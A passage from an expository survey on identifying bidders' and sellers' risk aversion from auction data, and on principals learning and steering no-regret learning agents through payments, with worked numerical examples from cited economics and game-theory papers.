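| Values | uniform on 0 to 1 | uniform on 0 to 0.75 |
| Top bid with two bidders | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top bid with three bidders | 0.667 | 0.6 |

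A third bidder makes everyone bid closer to their own value. The cautious bidders were already bidding two thirds of their values, so they have less room to raise their bids.

An observer who wrongly assumed risk neutrality would infer from the cautious bidders' bids that values go up to 1 in auctions with two bidders but only up to 0.9 in auctions with three. If she knows that the number of bidders does not affect values, these estimates contradict each other. She can then look for a utility function that makes them agree, and x^0.5 is the only power function that does.

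Guerre and colleagues prove that this works without assuming a power function. Their *exclusion restriction* is that the distribution of values does not depend on the number of bidders. Since bids increase with values, a bidder at a given rank, such as the 60th percentile, then has the same value in both kinds of auction. For each rank this gives

b₂ + λ⁻¹(R₂) = b₃ + λ⁻¹(R₃)

where b₂ and b₃ are the bids at that rank with two and three bidders, and R₂ and R₃ are the corresponding values of G/((I−1)g). The inverse function λ⁻¹ turns R into the bidder's gain, v − b.

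Take the cautious bidders. At the top rank, the bids are 0.5 and 0.6, R₂ is 0.5 and R₃ is 0.3. The gain at R = 0.5 must therefore be 0.1 larger than the gain at R = 0.3. At the 60th percentile, the bids are 0.3 and 0.36, R₂ is 0.3 and R₃ is 0.18, so the gain at 0.3 is 0.06 larger than the gain at 0.18. Continuing down the ranks, the observer finds that the gain at R = 0.5 is

0.1 + 0.06 + 0.036 + … = 0.25

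The bidder who bid 0.5 therefore has a value of 0.75. Starting the calculation from other ranks gives the rest of λ, and λ determines U up to multiplication by a constant. But no bidder in these auctions gains more than 0.25, so we cannot infer the utility of larger gains from the data.

Auctions with four bidders would provide a check, because their top bid should be 0.643 if the utility is x^0.5 and the exclusion restriction holds.

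### When better tracts attract more bidders

The exclusion restriction fails if companies can see which tracts are better and more companies bid on those tracts. Suppose the companies have utility x^0.5, and values go up to 0.75 on tracts with two bidders and up to 0.833 on tracts with three. The top bid with three bidders is 0.8 × 0.833 = 0.667. An observer who can't see the difference in quality will conclude that the companies are risk neutral.

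Grundl and Zhu (2016), in *Identification and Estimation of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions*, show that a weaker form of the restriction can still hold under this kind of selection. Suppose that, among tracts of the same quality, each company's private information is independent of the others'. A company's decision to bid then doesn't help predict the other companies' values, so the distribution of values for tracts of a given quality doesn't depend on how many companies bid. The observer still needs to account for quality, which she can't see.

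An observer can separate a tract's quality from companies' private reasons for valuing it by comparing bids in the same auction. If quality multiplies everyone's value and the utility is a power function, quality multiplies every bid too. A good tract then raises all the bids for it, while a company's private reasons affect only its own bid. For example, if the logarithms of the bids have a variance of 0.25 and two bids for the same tract have a covariance of 0.16, then quality accounts for 0.16 of the variance and private differences for 0.09. With further assumptions, the observer can recover the full distributions in the same way and then compare auctions with different numbers of bidders as before.

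Ignoring differences in tract quality can bias the estimate of risk aversion in either direction. If better tracts attract more bidders, bids rise more steeply with the number of bidders, which makes the bidders look less risk-averse. But differences in quality also spread the bids out, as risk aversion does, which makes the bidders look more risk-averse.

### Evidence from timber auctions

The United States Forest Service sells timber in both first-price and ascending auctions, and several studies have used its records to measure risk aversion. Lu and Perrigne compared the two formats in 2008. The prices in ascending auctions reveal the distribution of values without any assumption about risk. For example, with two bidders, the price is the lower of the two values, so

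probability that the price is below t = 2F(t) − F(t)²

Solving this for F gives the distribution of values. The observer then knows both the value and the sealed bid at each rank, and can work out the utility from them. In the invented example, an average ascending price of 0.25 would be evidence that the companies are cautious, and an average of 0.333 would be evidence that they are risk-neutral.

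Lu and Perrigne found that the bidders were risk-averse. Their method does not need the number of bidders to vary, but it has its own exclusion restriction, which is that companies must value the timber sold in the two formats alike. If the Forest Service had tended to use sealed bids for better tracts, companies would have appeared to sacrifice more profit in those auctions than they actually did.

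Grundl and Zhu, by contrast, allowed for differences in quality that the data don't record and found that timber bidders were close to risk neutral. Had they ignored these differences, they would have rejected risk neutrality. This casts doubt on the earlier findings of risk aversion, though those studies relied on different restrictions and may not all have the same bias.

Their estimate also depends on the exclusion restriction, which fails if values are still higher in auctions with more bidders after accounting for quality. They find that in this case, if the bids meet a further condition, the estimated utility is a bound on the true one, and any rejection of risk neutrality remains valid. The example with the better tracts shows why, since the error there hid risk aversion instead of creating the appearance of it. But the result doesn't show that a finding of risk neutrality, such as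 theirs for timber, remains valid.

Laboratory auctions avoid some of these problems because the experimenter assigns the bidders' values. Participants typically bid more than a risk-neutral bidder would, and risk aversion is a common explanation. Grundl and Zhu cite Bajari and Hortaçsu, who found that a standard model with risk-averse bidders fit experimental data better than some models that did not assume equilibrium.

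### Bidders who distrust the odds

A bidder may also bid high because she is unsure how strong her rivals are and assumes the worst. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. *Empirical Relevance of Ambiguity in First Price Auction Models* (Aryal and Kim, 2014) studies bidders who consider many distributions of values plausible and use the most pessimistic one. A function D describes their pessimism. If the true probability that a rival's value is below some level is γ, the bidder acts as if it were D(γ), which is no larger than γ.

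Suppose that D(γ) = γ² and the bidder is otherwise risk neutral. If a bid's true probability of winning is p, she values it at (v − b) × p². A bidder with correct beliefs and utility x^0.5 values it at √(v − b) × p, which is the square root of the same expression. Both expressions are largest at the same bid, whatever the number of rivals, so varying the number of bidders can't separate pessimism from risk aversion. In the example, the pessimists would have a top bid of 0.5 with two bidders, 0.6 with three and 0.643 with four, the same as the cautious companies.

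Aryal and Kim prove that this is a general problem. Even if the number of bidders has no effect on values, any bids that fit a model with ambiguity-averse bidders also fit some model with ordinary expected utility, unless the observer restricts the form of the utility.

Aryal and Kim therefore assume a power function and look at the lowest bids. If a bidder thinks every possible bid is 20% less likely to win than it really is, all her options look worse in the same proportion, so her best bid doesn't change. They require D to start with a positive slope, so pessimism has approximately this proportional effect on bidders with very low values. Their bids therefore reveal the power a, and the differences between auctions with more and fewer bidders then reveal D.

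The rule D(γ) = γ² violates this requirement because its slope at zero is zero, but D(γ) = γ(1 + γ)/2 satisfies it. With two bidders, risk-neutral pessimists who follow the second rule bid about half their value near the bottom of the range, as they would without ambiguity, while bidders with utility x^0.5 bid about two thirds. The observer therefore relies heavily on a few very low bids and on the assumption that the power function describes tiny gains as well as large ones.

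In simulations, Aryal and Kim found that ignoring ambiguity made the errors in the estimated distribution of values roughly four to twenty times larger. A seller who used these estimates to set the reserve price, the lowest price she would accept, earned about 3% less. In *Empirical relevance of ambiguity in first-price auctions*, Aryal, Grundl and colleagues (2018) also allowed for unobserved differences between tracts and found evidence of ambiguity in timber auctions.

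*Sealed Bid Auctions with Ambiguity* (Chen, Katuščák and Ozdenoren, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants bid lower in first-price auctions when they did not know the distribution of values, whereas the pessimists Aryal and Kim describe would have bid higher.

### When the value depends on what others know

The assumption of private values can be wrong too. Each company may have surveyed a different part of the tract, so its rivals' information would change its own estimate. Gimenes and Guerre's *Nonparametric identification of an interdependent value model with buyer covariates* (2019) cites Laffont and Vuong's 1996 result that bids from such *interdependent values* always fit some model with private values as well.

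Suppose two risk-neutral companies each receive a signal, uniform on 0 to 1, and the timber is worth the average of the two signals to both of them. In equilibrium, each bids half its signal. The bids are again uniform on 0 to 0.5, so the basic method gives a value of 0.6 for a company that bid 0.3. But that company's signal was 0.6, and it wins only if its rival's signal is lower. When it wins, its rival's signal averages 0.3, so the timber is worth only 0.45 to it on average.

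A third company would make matters worse. If the timber is worth the average of all three signals, the top bid is 0.556. An observer who assumed private values would find that the two-company and three-company auctions both fit the utility x^0.25 and values uniform on 0 to 0.625, and would conclude that these risk-neutral companies were very risk-averse. Auctions with four companies could expose the error, but she would need accurate data, because the top bid would be 0.563 and her model predicts 0.577.

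Gimenes and Guerre recover the interdependence from public facts about individual bidders, such as each one's distance from a work site or the length of the border its land shares with the tract. If a change in one company's position affects how another company bids, the observer can use this to work out how much the second company's value depends on the first one's information. Their model assumes risk neutrality, however, so it does not also recover an unknown utility.

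Uncertainty about the object can even reverse the effect of risk aversion. *On Risk Aversion in Auctions* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) gives two conditions under which a more risk-averse bidder prefers higher bids in a first-price auction. Winning must never leave her worse off than losing, and winning with a low bid must leave her better off than winning only with a high one. Both conditions hold if she knows her value. But suppose the timber could be worth either 100 or 20, and she is considering a bid of 40. Winning could then cost her 20, so bidding more no longer works as insurance, and she may bid less out of caution. Pease and Whitmeyer also prove that in a *second-price auction*, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, this kind of risk leads more risk-averse bidders to bid lower, provided they know what they will have if they lose.

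### What a reserve price reveals about the seller

The seller also makes a choice that depends on her attitude to risk. A high reserve price may bring in more money, but it also makes it more likely that nobody buys. Gimenes, Qi and Srisuma (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Seller Risk Aversion in Ascending Auctions*, believe they are the first to recover a seller's risk aversion from auction data. They show that the best reserve price r satisfies

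U(r) − U(W) = U′(r) × (1 − F(r)) / f(r)

where W is what the object is worth to the seller and f is the density of the bidders' values. The left-hand side is what she loses if a slightly higher reserve price drives away the only willing buyer. The right-hand side reflects the extra money she gets if that buyer stays.

Suppose bidders' values are uniform on 0 to 1 and the object is worth 0.2 to the seller. A risk-neutral seller sets a reserve price of 0.6, and a seller with a square-root utility sets 0.556. Gimenes and colleagues prove that more risk-averse sellers always set lower reserve prices, so if the seller's utility belongs to a family with one unknown parameter, the reserve price identifies that parameter. They estimate F, the distribution of bidders' values, from winning bids, as Lu and Perrigne do.

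This depends on knowing W. A risk-neutral seller to whom the object is worth 0.111 would also set a reserve price of 0.556.

Gimenes and colleagues applied their method to auctions of foreclosed property in São Paulo, where the sellers were banks, private companies and the state's court of justice. They found that the sellers were risk-averse. A model with risk-averse sellers fit the reserve prices much better than one with risk-neutral sellers, which predicted higher prices than the sellers set. (They write in their abstract that the risk-neutral model predicts prices that are too low, but this contradicts their theorem and introduction.) They suggest that the sellers may have worried about maintenance costs, falling property values or deadlines for selling. But costs and deadlines also make an unsold property worth less to its owner, so a risk-neutral bank with a deadline could look risk-averse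 if the data overstated W.

### Bidders who are still learning

All of these methods assume that bidders have already found their best responses. This is doubtful in search engines' advertising auctions, where an advertiser may compete thousands of times a day and use an algorithm to adjust its bids. In 2015 Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos proposed the weaker assumption that each advertiser is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that its average payoff approaches what it would have earned with the best fixed bid in hindsight. The remaining shortfall is its *regret*.

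They assume that the advertiser's payoff is its value v for each click, times the number of clicks, minus what it pays. If its average regret is at most ε, then for every fixed bid b′ it could have made instead,

v × (extra clicks from b′) ≤ (extra cost of b′) + ε

The search engine can compute the extra clicks and cost by rerunning the recorded auctions with b′ in place of the advertiser's actual bids. Each alternative bid then gives one linear inequality in v and ε.

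Suppose an advertiser pays €8 a day for 10 clicks. A higher fixed bid would have brought 14 clicks for €14, and a lower one 6 clicks for €4. If the advertiser has no regret, the 4 extra clicks are worth at most €6 to it and the last 4 it bought are worth at least €4, so it values each click at between €1 and €1.50. If its regret could be as high as €1 a day, the range widens to between €0.75 and €1.75.

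The inequalities can also show that the advertiser has not found its best bid. If the lower bid would have cost only €1, a bidder without regret would have to value a click at both at least €1.75 and at most €1.50. The smallest regret that removes this contradiction is €0.50 a day, with a value of €1.625 per click. An observer who assumed equilibrium would have to reject the model, but Nekipelov and colleagues can still report which combinations of value and regret are possible. They applied the method to data from Microsoft's search auctions and inferred that advertisers typically bid well below their values.

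The method relaxes its assumptions about how the bidder behaves but still assumes a fixed form for the objective. If the advertiser in the example can spend only €8 a day, it may turn down 4 extra clicks for €6 even though each is worth €3 to it. The observer would then underestimate how much the advertiser values a click, and more observations would not correct the error while the budget stayed the same.

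## Paying agents to reveal their utilities, and adjusting incentives without recovering them

A search engine that runs advertising auctions both observes its advertisers and sets the rules, so it can offer a discount on some bids and see which advertisers change what they do. Economists call such a rule-setter a *principal*. She can change the mechanism, but the agents choose the actions. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask whether a principal can use payments to learn agents' utilities when she knows only that they lie between 0 and 1.

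Each agent's utility is a table with one number for every combination of actions, with no formula assumed. The agents can be any no-regret learners, and they needn't know their own utilities at the start. In each round the principal sets a payment for every action, the agents choose without seeing the payments in advance, and the principal observes their choices. Each agent's total regret over T rounds is at most C√T, where C is larger for slower learners.

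### Why a binary search fails

Suppose an agent has two actions, A, worth 0.8 to it, and B, worth 0.2. The principal could offer a payment for B, raising it when the agent plays A and lowering it when the agent plays B, and halving the step each time. If the agent considered only the current round, the payment would converge to 0.6, the difference between the two utilities.

A no-regret agent's choices also depend on past payoffs. Suppose the principal pays the agent 1 per round to play action B for 1,000 rounds. Including the payment, B gives the agent 1.2 per round and A gives 0.8, so B builds up a lead of 400. When the principal cuts the payment to 0.5, A becomes better by 0.1 per round. But an agent that favours the action with the higher total so far, as many no-regret algorithms do, will keep playing B for another 4,000 rounds. If the principal doesn't wait that long, she will wrongly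 conclude that 0.5 is enough to make the agent prefer B.

An agent that reacts quickly causes a different problem. Suppose she pays the agent 1 each time it plays B for 1,000 rounds, then pays nothing for 1,000 rounds, and the agent always plays the better action. It earns 2,000, which is 400 more than it would have earned by always playing A, the best fixed action. It could then play B without payment for more than 660 rounds, losing 0.6 each time, before it had any regret. During those rounds, the assumption that it is a no-regret learner doesn't restrict its behaviour.

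### Lowering the payment on whatever the agent plays

Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the payments a little in every round. With m actions, the payments always add up to m, and each lies between 0 and 2. The principal starts by paying 1 for every action. After each round, she lowers the payment for the action the agent played and raises the others to keep the total at m. At the end, she averages each action's payments over all the rounds.

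Subtracting the average utility, 0.5, from both of the agent's utilities gives centred utilities of 0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. If the principal pays 0.7 for A and 1.3 for B, both actions are worth 1 to the agent, who is indifferent between them. In general, the payment for each action settles around 1 minus its centred utility, so the principal can infer the utilities from the average payments.

The argument treats the payments as a *zero-sum game*, in which the principal loses whatever the agent gains. The centred utilities sum to 0 and the payments sum to m, so the m actions are always worth 1 on average. If one action is worth less than 1, another is worth more, and the agent can play that one. The principal can therefore hold the agent to 1 only by making all the actions worth the same.

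With 200 rounds, the algorithm's step size is √(2/200) = 0.1, which lowers the payment for the chosen action by 0.05 and raises the other by 0.05. An agent that reacts immediately plays A six times, and the payments reach 0.7 and 1.3. An agent that follows the totals overshoots, playing A for 13 rounds until the payments are 0.35 and 1.65, because only then would B have earned as much as A overall. But the average payments over those 13 rounds are exactly 0.7 and 1.3. The agent's memory made the binary search fail, but it is not a problem here because the principal uses the average too.

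The proof for other no-regret learners is similar. Suppose the average payments made A worth 1.1. An agent that always played A would have earned 1.1 a round. But the principal's updates are themselves a no-regret algorithm, which keeps the agent's actual earnings close to 1. The agent's regret would then be about 0.1 a round, which a no-regret learner can't sustain for long. The principal can make these updates without knowing the utilities because she only needs to see what the agent plays.

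To learn the utilities to within ε, the algorithm needs a number of rounds that grows as

(m³ + C²m²)/ε²

The first term comes from the principal's own regret and the second from the agent's. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. With two actions, C = 1 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 4,800 rounds, times a constant that the theorem does not specify. The principal pays about 1 in each round, which is more than either action is worth to the agent.

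No method can avoid the dependence on C and ε. An agent can act as if B were worth 0.25 instead of 0.2 and lose at most 0.05 a round. This loss stays within its regret allowance for up to 100C² rounds, so over that period its behaviour can't be distinguished from that of an agent for which B is worth 0.25. The general lower bound is C²/(4ε²) rounds.

### Several agents

With several agents, each one's utility can depend on what the others do. Suppose two shops each choose a high or a low price. To learn the first shop's utilities, the principal has to see how it chooses when the second shop's price is high and when it is low. So she sends the second shop a *signal* that names a price, and pays it 2 for charging that price. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so obeying is better than disobeying by at least 1, and a no-regret learner will soon obey almost always. Meanwhile, she sends the first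 shop a different signal and runs the single-agent algorithm on it. She then swaps the shops' roles to learn the second shop's utilities.

The signals also keep the agents' memories apart. Without them, the second shop might reach its own turn far ahead of every fixed action and behave arbitrarily until it had used up the lead. For this to work, each shop must have low regret for every signal separately, which is a stronger assumption than low regret overall. (With such agents the principal could rescue the binary search too, by sending a new signal whenever she changed a payment.)

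The number of rounds is polynomial in M, the number of combinations of actions, but M grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the principal can't avoid this growth if she wants to learn every utility, because the tables of n agents contain roughly nM numbers and she may see only one combination of actions in each round.

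Even then, she learns only how each agent compares its own actions. An agent with utilities of 0.6 and 0 behaves like one with utilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Or suppose the second shop plays loud music that annoys the first shop's owner. If the music annoys him equally at either price, it doesn't affect which price he charges, so she can't learn this from his behaviour. Two games are *strategically equivalent* if each agent's utilities differ between them only by amounts that the agent's own choice can't affect. Knowing a game up to strategic equivalence is enough to predict what the agents will do, but not to say whether they would all be better off doing something else.

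### Steering agents towards an outcome

A principal usually wants to know agents' utilities so she can change what they do, which this literature calls *steering*. Earlier work on steering no-regret learners mostly assumed that she already knew their utilities. Zhang, Chen and colleagues drop this assumption. Their principal first learns the utilities, then chooses the outcome that is best for her after subtracting her payments.

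Suppose she gains 1 whenever the agent with utilities 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B plays B. Once she knows the difference, she can pay slightly more than 0.6 for B in every round and keep almost 0.4. If B were worth only 0.5 to her, she would do better to pay nothing and let the agent play A.

With several agents, a promise of payment may be enough to change their behavior. Suppose two firms use an old file format. Each gets 0.5 if both use the old format, 0.8 if both use a new one, and 0 if they differ. The principal promises 2 to any firm that adopts the new format while the other doesn't. Adopting is now better whatever the other firm does, so both adopt, and she never has to pay the 2. She still has to add a small bonus for adopting, because her estimates of the firms' utilities may be slightly wrong.

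Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that this approach gets close to the best average result that any principal could guarantee against no-regret learners, even one who knew all the utilities from the start. The shortfall after T rounds shrinks as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. They leave open whether a principal could steer agents faster by not learning their whole utility tables.

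### When the principal cannot pay

A principal who can't pay an agent can influence it only through her own actions. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. A leader who knows a no-regret learner's payoffs can steer it to the best outcome she could get by committing to a strategy. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that this is impossible in general if she doesn't know the learner's payoffs.

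They use one game for the leader and two possible learners. The version below sets their small constant to 0.1.

| Leader's action, learner's action | Leader's payoff | First learner's payoff | Second learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| top, left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| top, right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| bottom, left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bottom, right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The first learner always prefers right, so the leader should always play bottom and collect 0.1 a round. Against the second learner, she should play top slightly more than half the time. The learner then prefers left, and the leader earns almost 0.5 a round.

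The second learner can imitate the first by always playing right. As long as the leader plays bottom at least half the time, no fixed action would have earned the second learner more, so it has no regret. The leader could tell the two apart by playing top for long enough, but she loses money by doing so if she is facing the first learner. Whatever algorithm she uses, some no-regret learner makes her lose a fixed amount per round in one of the two games.

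The same trick leaves the agent worse off when the principal pays it. If the agent with utilities 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B pretended to prefer B by always playing it, the payment for B would fall to 0 and the payment for A would rise to 2. The agent would then earn 0.2 a round when it could earn 2.8 by playing A.

The two results differ in more than payments. In the impossibility proof, the learner decides how much regret to tolerate after the leader has fixed her algorithm, so it can always outlast her experiments. If the leader knew that the learner's regret would never exceed 3√T, or 3,000 in a million rounds, she could play top for the first 50,000 rounds to tell the two learners apart. The second learner would have to play left at least 47,000 times, while the first could do so at most 30,000 times without exceeding the bound. The leader would give up 5% of what she could earn from the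 first learner.

Knowing how the learner updates its strategy helps even more. If the learner has two actions and always shifts towards the better response to the leader's last move, each shift reveals which action it prefers, and a binary search works after all. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar also show how to recover the payoffs, up to strategic equivalence and scale, from a learner that uses a standard update rule with a known step size. The leader then has to play slightly away from the optimum. If she played top exactly half the time, the second learner would be indifferent and could play right, so she should play top 51% of the time and accept a payoff of 0.49.

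Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, are more optimistic about learning in principle, but not about how long it takes. They show how to adapt any method that works with a follower who always gives the best response to work with a no-regret learner, though the number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of responses the original method needs. In one of their games, the leader can learn her best strategy quickly if the learner has no *swap regret*, meaning that it could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Against learners that favour the action with the best average payoff so far, the time is exponential in the number of actions.

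### Varying the leader's own strategy

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who faces a more predictable follower, one who is Boltzmann-rational and responds only to the leader's current strategy. It shows that even unlimited observations can be useless if the leader never changes her strategy.

Suppose a ranger patrols the north or the south of a park, and a poacher chooses where to hunt. The south is always worth 1 to the poacher, and the north is worth 2 if the ranger is in the south and 0 if she is in the north. If she patrols each half equally often, the north is worth 1 on average. A second poacher, who gets 1 in the north wherever the ranger is, would behave identically under this schedule, but patrols in the north deter only the first. If the ranger is always in the north and β is 2, the first poacher hunts there 12% of the time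 and the second 50%.

A single strategy is not enough here, because it reveals only one average and the ranger wants to know two numbers. Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm starts with a planned set of strategies, then repeatedly chooses the one whose response should be most informative. The loss from using the estimated reward shrinks as 1/√K after K observations, and they prove that no method can beat this rate in the hardest cases. In simulations of a realistic anti-poaching problem, the algorithm did about as well as or better than methods that learned from a fixed equilibrium.

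The reward must be a weighted sum of known features. This form can represent an arbitrary reward table if each combination of actions has its own feature, but the number of observations needed grows with the number of features. A stronger assumption is that the agent follows the Boltzmann formula with a known β. Zhang, Chen and colleagues allow the agent to respond in any way that keeps its regret low.

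### Adjusting a mechanism by a test

A regulator may care less about what each agent wants than about whether the agents do well as a group. In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences*, Snow and Krishnamurthy (2024) propose a way to adjust a mechanism towards a *socially optimal* outcome, which maximises the sum of the agents' utilities, by observing only what the agents do.

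In one of their examples, firms share a band of radio spectrum, and a regulator sets a price that depends on congestion. At each price, she also varies the limits on what each firm can do and records the resulting equilibria. Then she checks whether there are numbers u and positive numbers λ for each firm such that, for every pair of limits s and t,

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t g_t(μ_s)

where μ_s is the firm's strategy under limit s and g_t measures how far that strategy exceeds limit t, with negative values for strategies within it. These are Afriat's inequalities again, with one set for each firm and limits in place of budgets. Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that such numbers exist exactly when some concave utilities would make the observed behaviour socially optimal.

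If no such numbers exist, the regulator computes the *Pareto gap*, the smallest r for which the inequalities hold after she adds λ_t r to the right-hand side. She then looks for a price with a smaller gap. Suppose the current price is 2. She tries 2.1 and 1.9 and finds gaps of 0.30 and 0.34, so the gap falls by about 0.2 for each unit of price. With a step size of 0.5, she raises the price to 2.1. If the mechanism has many parameters, she changes all of them at random at once, so she still compares only two versions per step. The method also adds random noise to help it escape local optima, and it converges to the smallest possible gap as the numbers of steps and observations grow.

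A gap of zero doesn't prove that the agents' behaviour is socially optimal. Suppose two firms each gain 1 for every unit of their own transmission power and lose 2 for every unit of the other's. Both transmit at their limit. If the limit is 1, each ends up with −1, although both would have 0 if they stayed silent. The gap is still zero because the behaviour also fits two firms that care only about their own power, and for those firms transmitting at the limit would be socially optimal. Each firm's loss from interference depends only on what the other firm does, like the annoyance from the loud music, so it doesn't affect the firm's own choice.

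Snow and Krishnamurthy describe a gap of zero as achieving social optimality, but by their theorem it implies only that *some* utilities would make the behaviour optimal. Even the best outcome for these two firms, silence, would produce a positive gap, because when s and t are the same, the inequality requires a firm to use its whole limit. Snow and Krishnamurthy assume that each agent's utility increases with its own action, so an agent in their model would not choose silence, but a regulator might well want to bring it about.

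Their simulation is more encouraging. Four firms with hidden valuations shared a band, and as the regulator adjusted the price, the gap fell and the firms' total utility rose. The changes were modest, at most about 3% and 6%, and the gap did not reach zero. The approach is also demanding in practice, since the regulator had to let the firms settle into an equilibrium under ten different limits each time she tested a price.

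### Agents that mislead the principal

An agent that knows a principal is learning its utilities may have a reason to misrepresent them. Suppose the agent's utilities for actions A and B are 0.8 and 0.2, and the principal will spend 1,000 rounds learning them and then 10,000 rounds paying the agent to play B. If the agent acts as if B were worth 0, the payments for A and B settle at 0.6 and 1.4 instead of 0.7 and 1.3. To keep them there, the agent has to play A half the time, although B now brings 0.2 more, so it loses an average of 0.1 a round, or 100 in total. Afterwards the principal pays 0.8 a round for B instead of 0.6, and the agent gains 2,000.

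The no-regret assumption limits this kind of deception but doesn't exclude it. Regret compares the agent's choices with alternatives under the payments it faced, so it leaves out what the agent gains later by deceiving. With C = 1, the assumption allows the agent a regret of about 105 over the 11,000 rounds, which is enough to cover what it loses by pretending. If the principal spent 5,000 of them learning, the same allowance would let the agent distort the difference by only about 0.04. But a far-sighted agent might not care about its regret at all.

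Bergerault and colleagues' ranger has no protection against this. A poacher who realised that she was experimenting could avoid the richest area for a season, and she would conclude that it didn't attract him. Snow and Krishnamurthy assume that agents treat each round as a separate game, but a firm that understood the regulator's procedure could leave part of its limit unused whenever the price was high, which would increase the gap and lead the regulator to lower the price.

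*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) designs an algorithm for dealing with an agent that plans ahead in this way. Suppose a company hires the same repairman every day. He sees whether the job is easy or hard, reports this to the company, receives terms that depend on his report, and does the work unobserved. The company doesn't know his utility, or even how its own reward depends on the terms and his work. It sees only his report and its reward that day. He might call easy jobs hard for a month to convince the company that it has to offer generous terms.

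The company's first defence is to delay its response to his actions. Suppose his discount factor γ is 0.9 per day, and by making a false report he would lose 0.1 today and gain 5 once the company reacted to it. If the company waits 38 days before using the report, the gain of 5 is worth less than 0.1 to him today, so he no longer benefits from lying. He then behaves almost as if only the current day mattered.

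The company can now learn from his reports. Wu and colleagues treat his utility for each kind of job as a direction, since its scale doesn't affect his choices. The company offers terms under which his best report depends on that direction, so his report rules out some of the possibilities, and it repeats this over narrower ranges. If he cared only about money and free time, for example, one report might earn him €20 and another an extra hour off, and his choice would show whether he values the hour at more than €20. The kind of job varies from day to day and the company can't see it, so a further step has to work out which reports concern the same kind of job.

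Finally, the company considers only terms under which he would still report honestly if its estimate of his utility were slightly wrong. Among these, it picks the terms that would be best for it under the most favourable estimate of its own reward that the data allow. If it earns less than that estimate predicted, it can use the result to improve the estimate. Wu and colleagues prove that the company's total loss, compared with the best terms it could have offered a short-sighted agent, grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

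This approach still recovers much of the agent's utility, and it covers only one agent at a time. It also depends on the agent's impatience. If γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the company in the example has to wait 390 days instead of 38. If the repairman valued future rewards as much as present ones, no delay would be long enough.

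## Inferring a hidden payoff rule from agents that are still learning

Unlike a principal who sets payments, an outside observer doesn't know what the payments are and can't change them to see what happens. Suppose a delivery platform pays its couriers by a secret rule. Each evening, every courier chooses to work in the city centre or the suburbs, and his pay depends partly on where the others go. A labour inspector has a record of everyone's choices but not of their pay. She wants to infer the payoff rule, which could be any function of the couriers' choices.

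### What settled behaviour reveals

Suppose the couriers have settled into a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could earn more by changing only his own behaviour. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) that if a rule pays zero whatever anyone does, every pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium. The couriers' behaviour therefore fits that rule as well as the true one. The usual remedy is to assume a payoff formula with a few unknown parameters, but the inspector has no formula to start from.

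Less trivial rules are also hard to tell apart. If a courier sometimes works in the centre and sometimes in the suburbs, in equilibrium he must expect to earn the same in both. Reversing the sign of every payment to him keeps those expected earnings equal, so the inspector can't tell whether the platform pays him to avoid the other couriers or to join them.

In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) estimate the whole feasible set for two players instead of choosing one payoff table from it. Their procedure counts how often each player takes each action, then returns every pair of payoff tables for which those frequencies form an equilibrium. They also study how many rounds the procedure needs.

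The main obstacle is actions that players take very rarely. Suppose one courier is always in the centre. If the other always works in the suburbs, the suburbs must pay him at least as much as the centre. But if he works in the centre on one evening in a million, an exact equilibrium requires both areas to pay him the same. The inspector can't distinguish these patterns in any realistic record, although they imply very different feasible sets. Without a lower limit on how rare an action can be, no fixed number of rounds is enough to tell them apart.

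If players take every action they use with a probability of at least π_min, the number of rounds grows as

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ))/ε²

where n is the number of actions each player has, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and ε is the acceptable error, meaning the furthest that a table in either the true or the estimated set may lie from the other set. The first term is the time it takes to see every action that is in use. For π_min = 1% and δ = 5%, it is about 298 rounds. The second term is the time it takes to measure the frequencies, and halving ε multiplies it by four.

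The limit on rare actions is unnecessary if the players are only approximately in equilibrium, so that each could gain up to τ by switching. The number of rounds needed then grows as (n + log(1/δ))/(ε²τ) when ε is small, so reducing τ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as much data. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. More data make the estimate of the feasible set more accurate but don't shrink the set itself, which always contains the table whose payoffs are all zero.

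### When the equilibrium is noisy

Recorded behaviour may also differ from equilibrium because of measurement errors or players' mistakes. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, September 2026) extends the suboptimality loss to games. It scores a candidate payoff rule by adding up what each player could gain by changing only his own action, and compares this loss with the first-order loss that Bertsimas and colleagues used.

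Suppose a firm can produce up to 10 units and earns 10q − q² from producing q. Its best choice is 5, but its recorded choice is 4. The suboptimality loss is the profit it appears to have given up, 25 − 24 = 1. The first-order loss is the slope at 4 times the largest possible increase in output, 2 × 6 = 12. A learner that minimises the first-order loss can reduce it by inferring a flatter profit function, even if that function predicts badly.

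Feik and colleagues tested both losses on 50 simulated games in which 20 firms sold to seven markets. With almost no noise, both methods predicted new equilibria nearly perfectly from 20 observed ones. When the noise exceeded about 5% of the equilibrium quantities, the first-order method's error rose sharply, while the new method's error grew gradually. In very noisy data, adding observations made the first-order method worse.

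This helps when records are imperfect, but not when the functional form of the utility is unknown, because Feik and colleagues assume that each player's utility is a weighted sum of known features. They can recover the weights only up to scale.

### Using the period before agents settle

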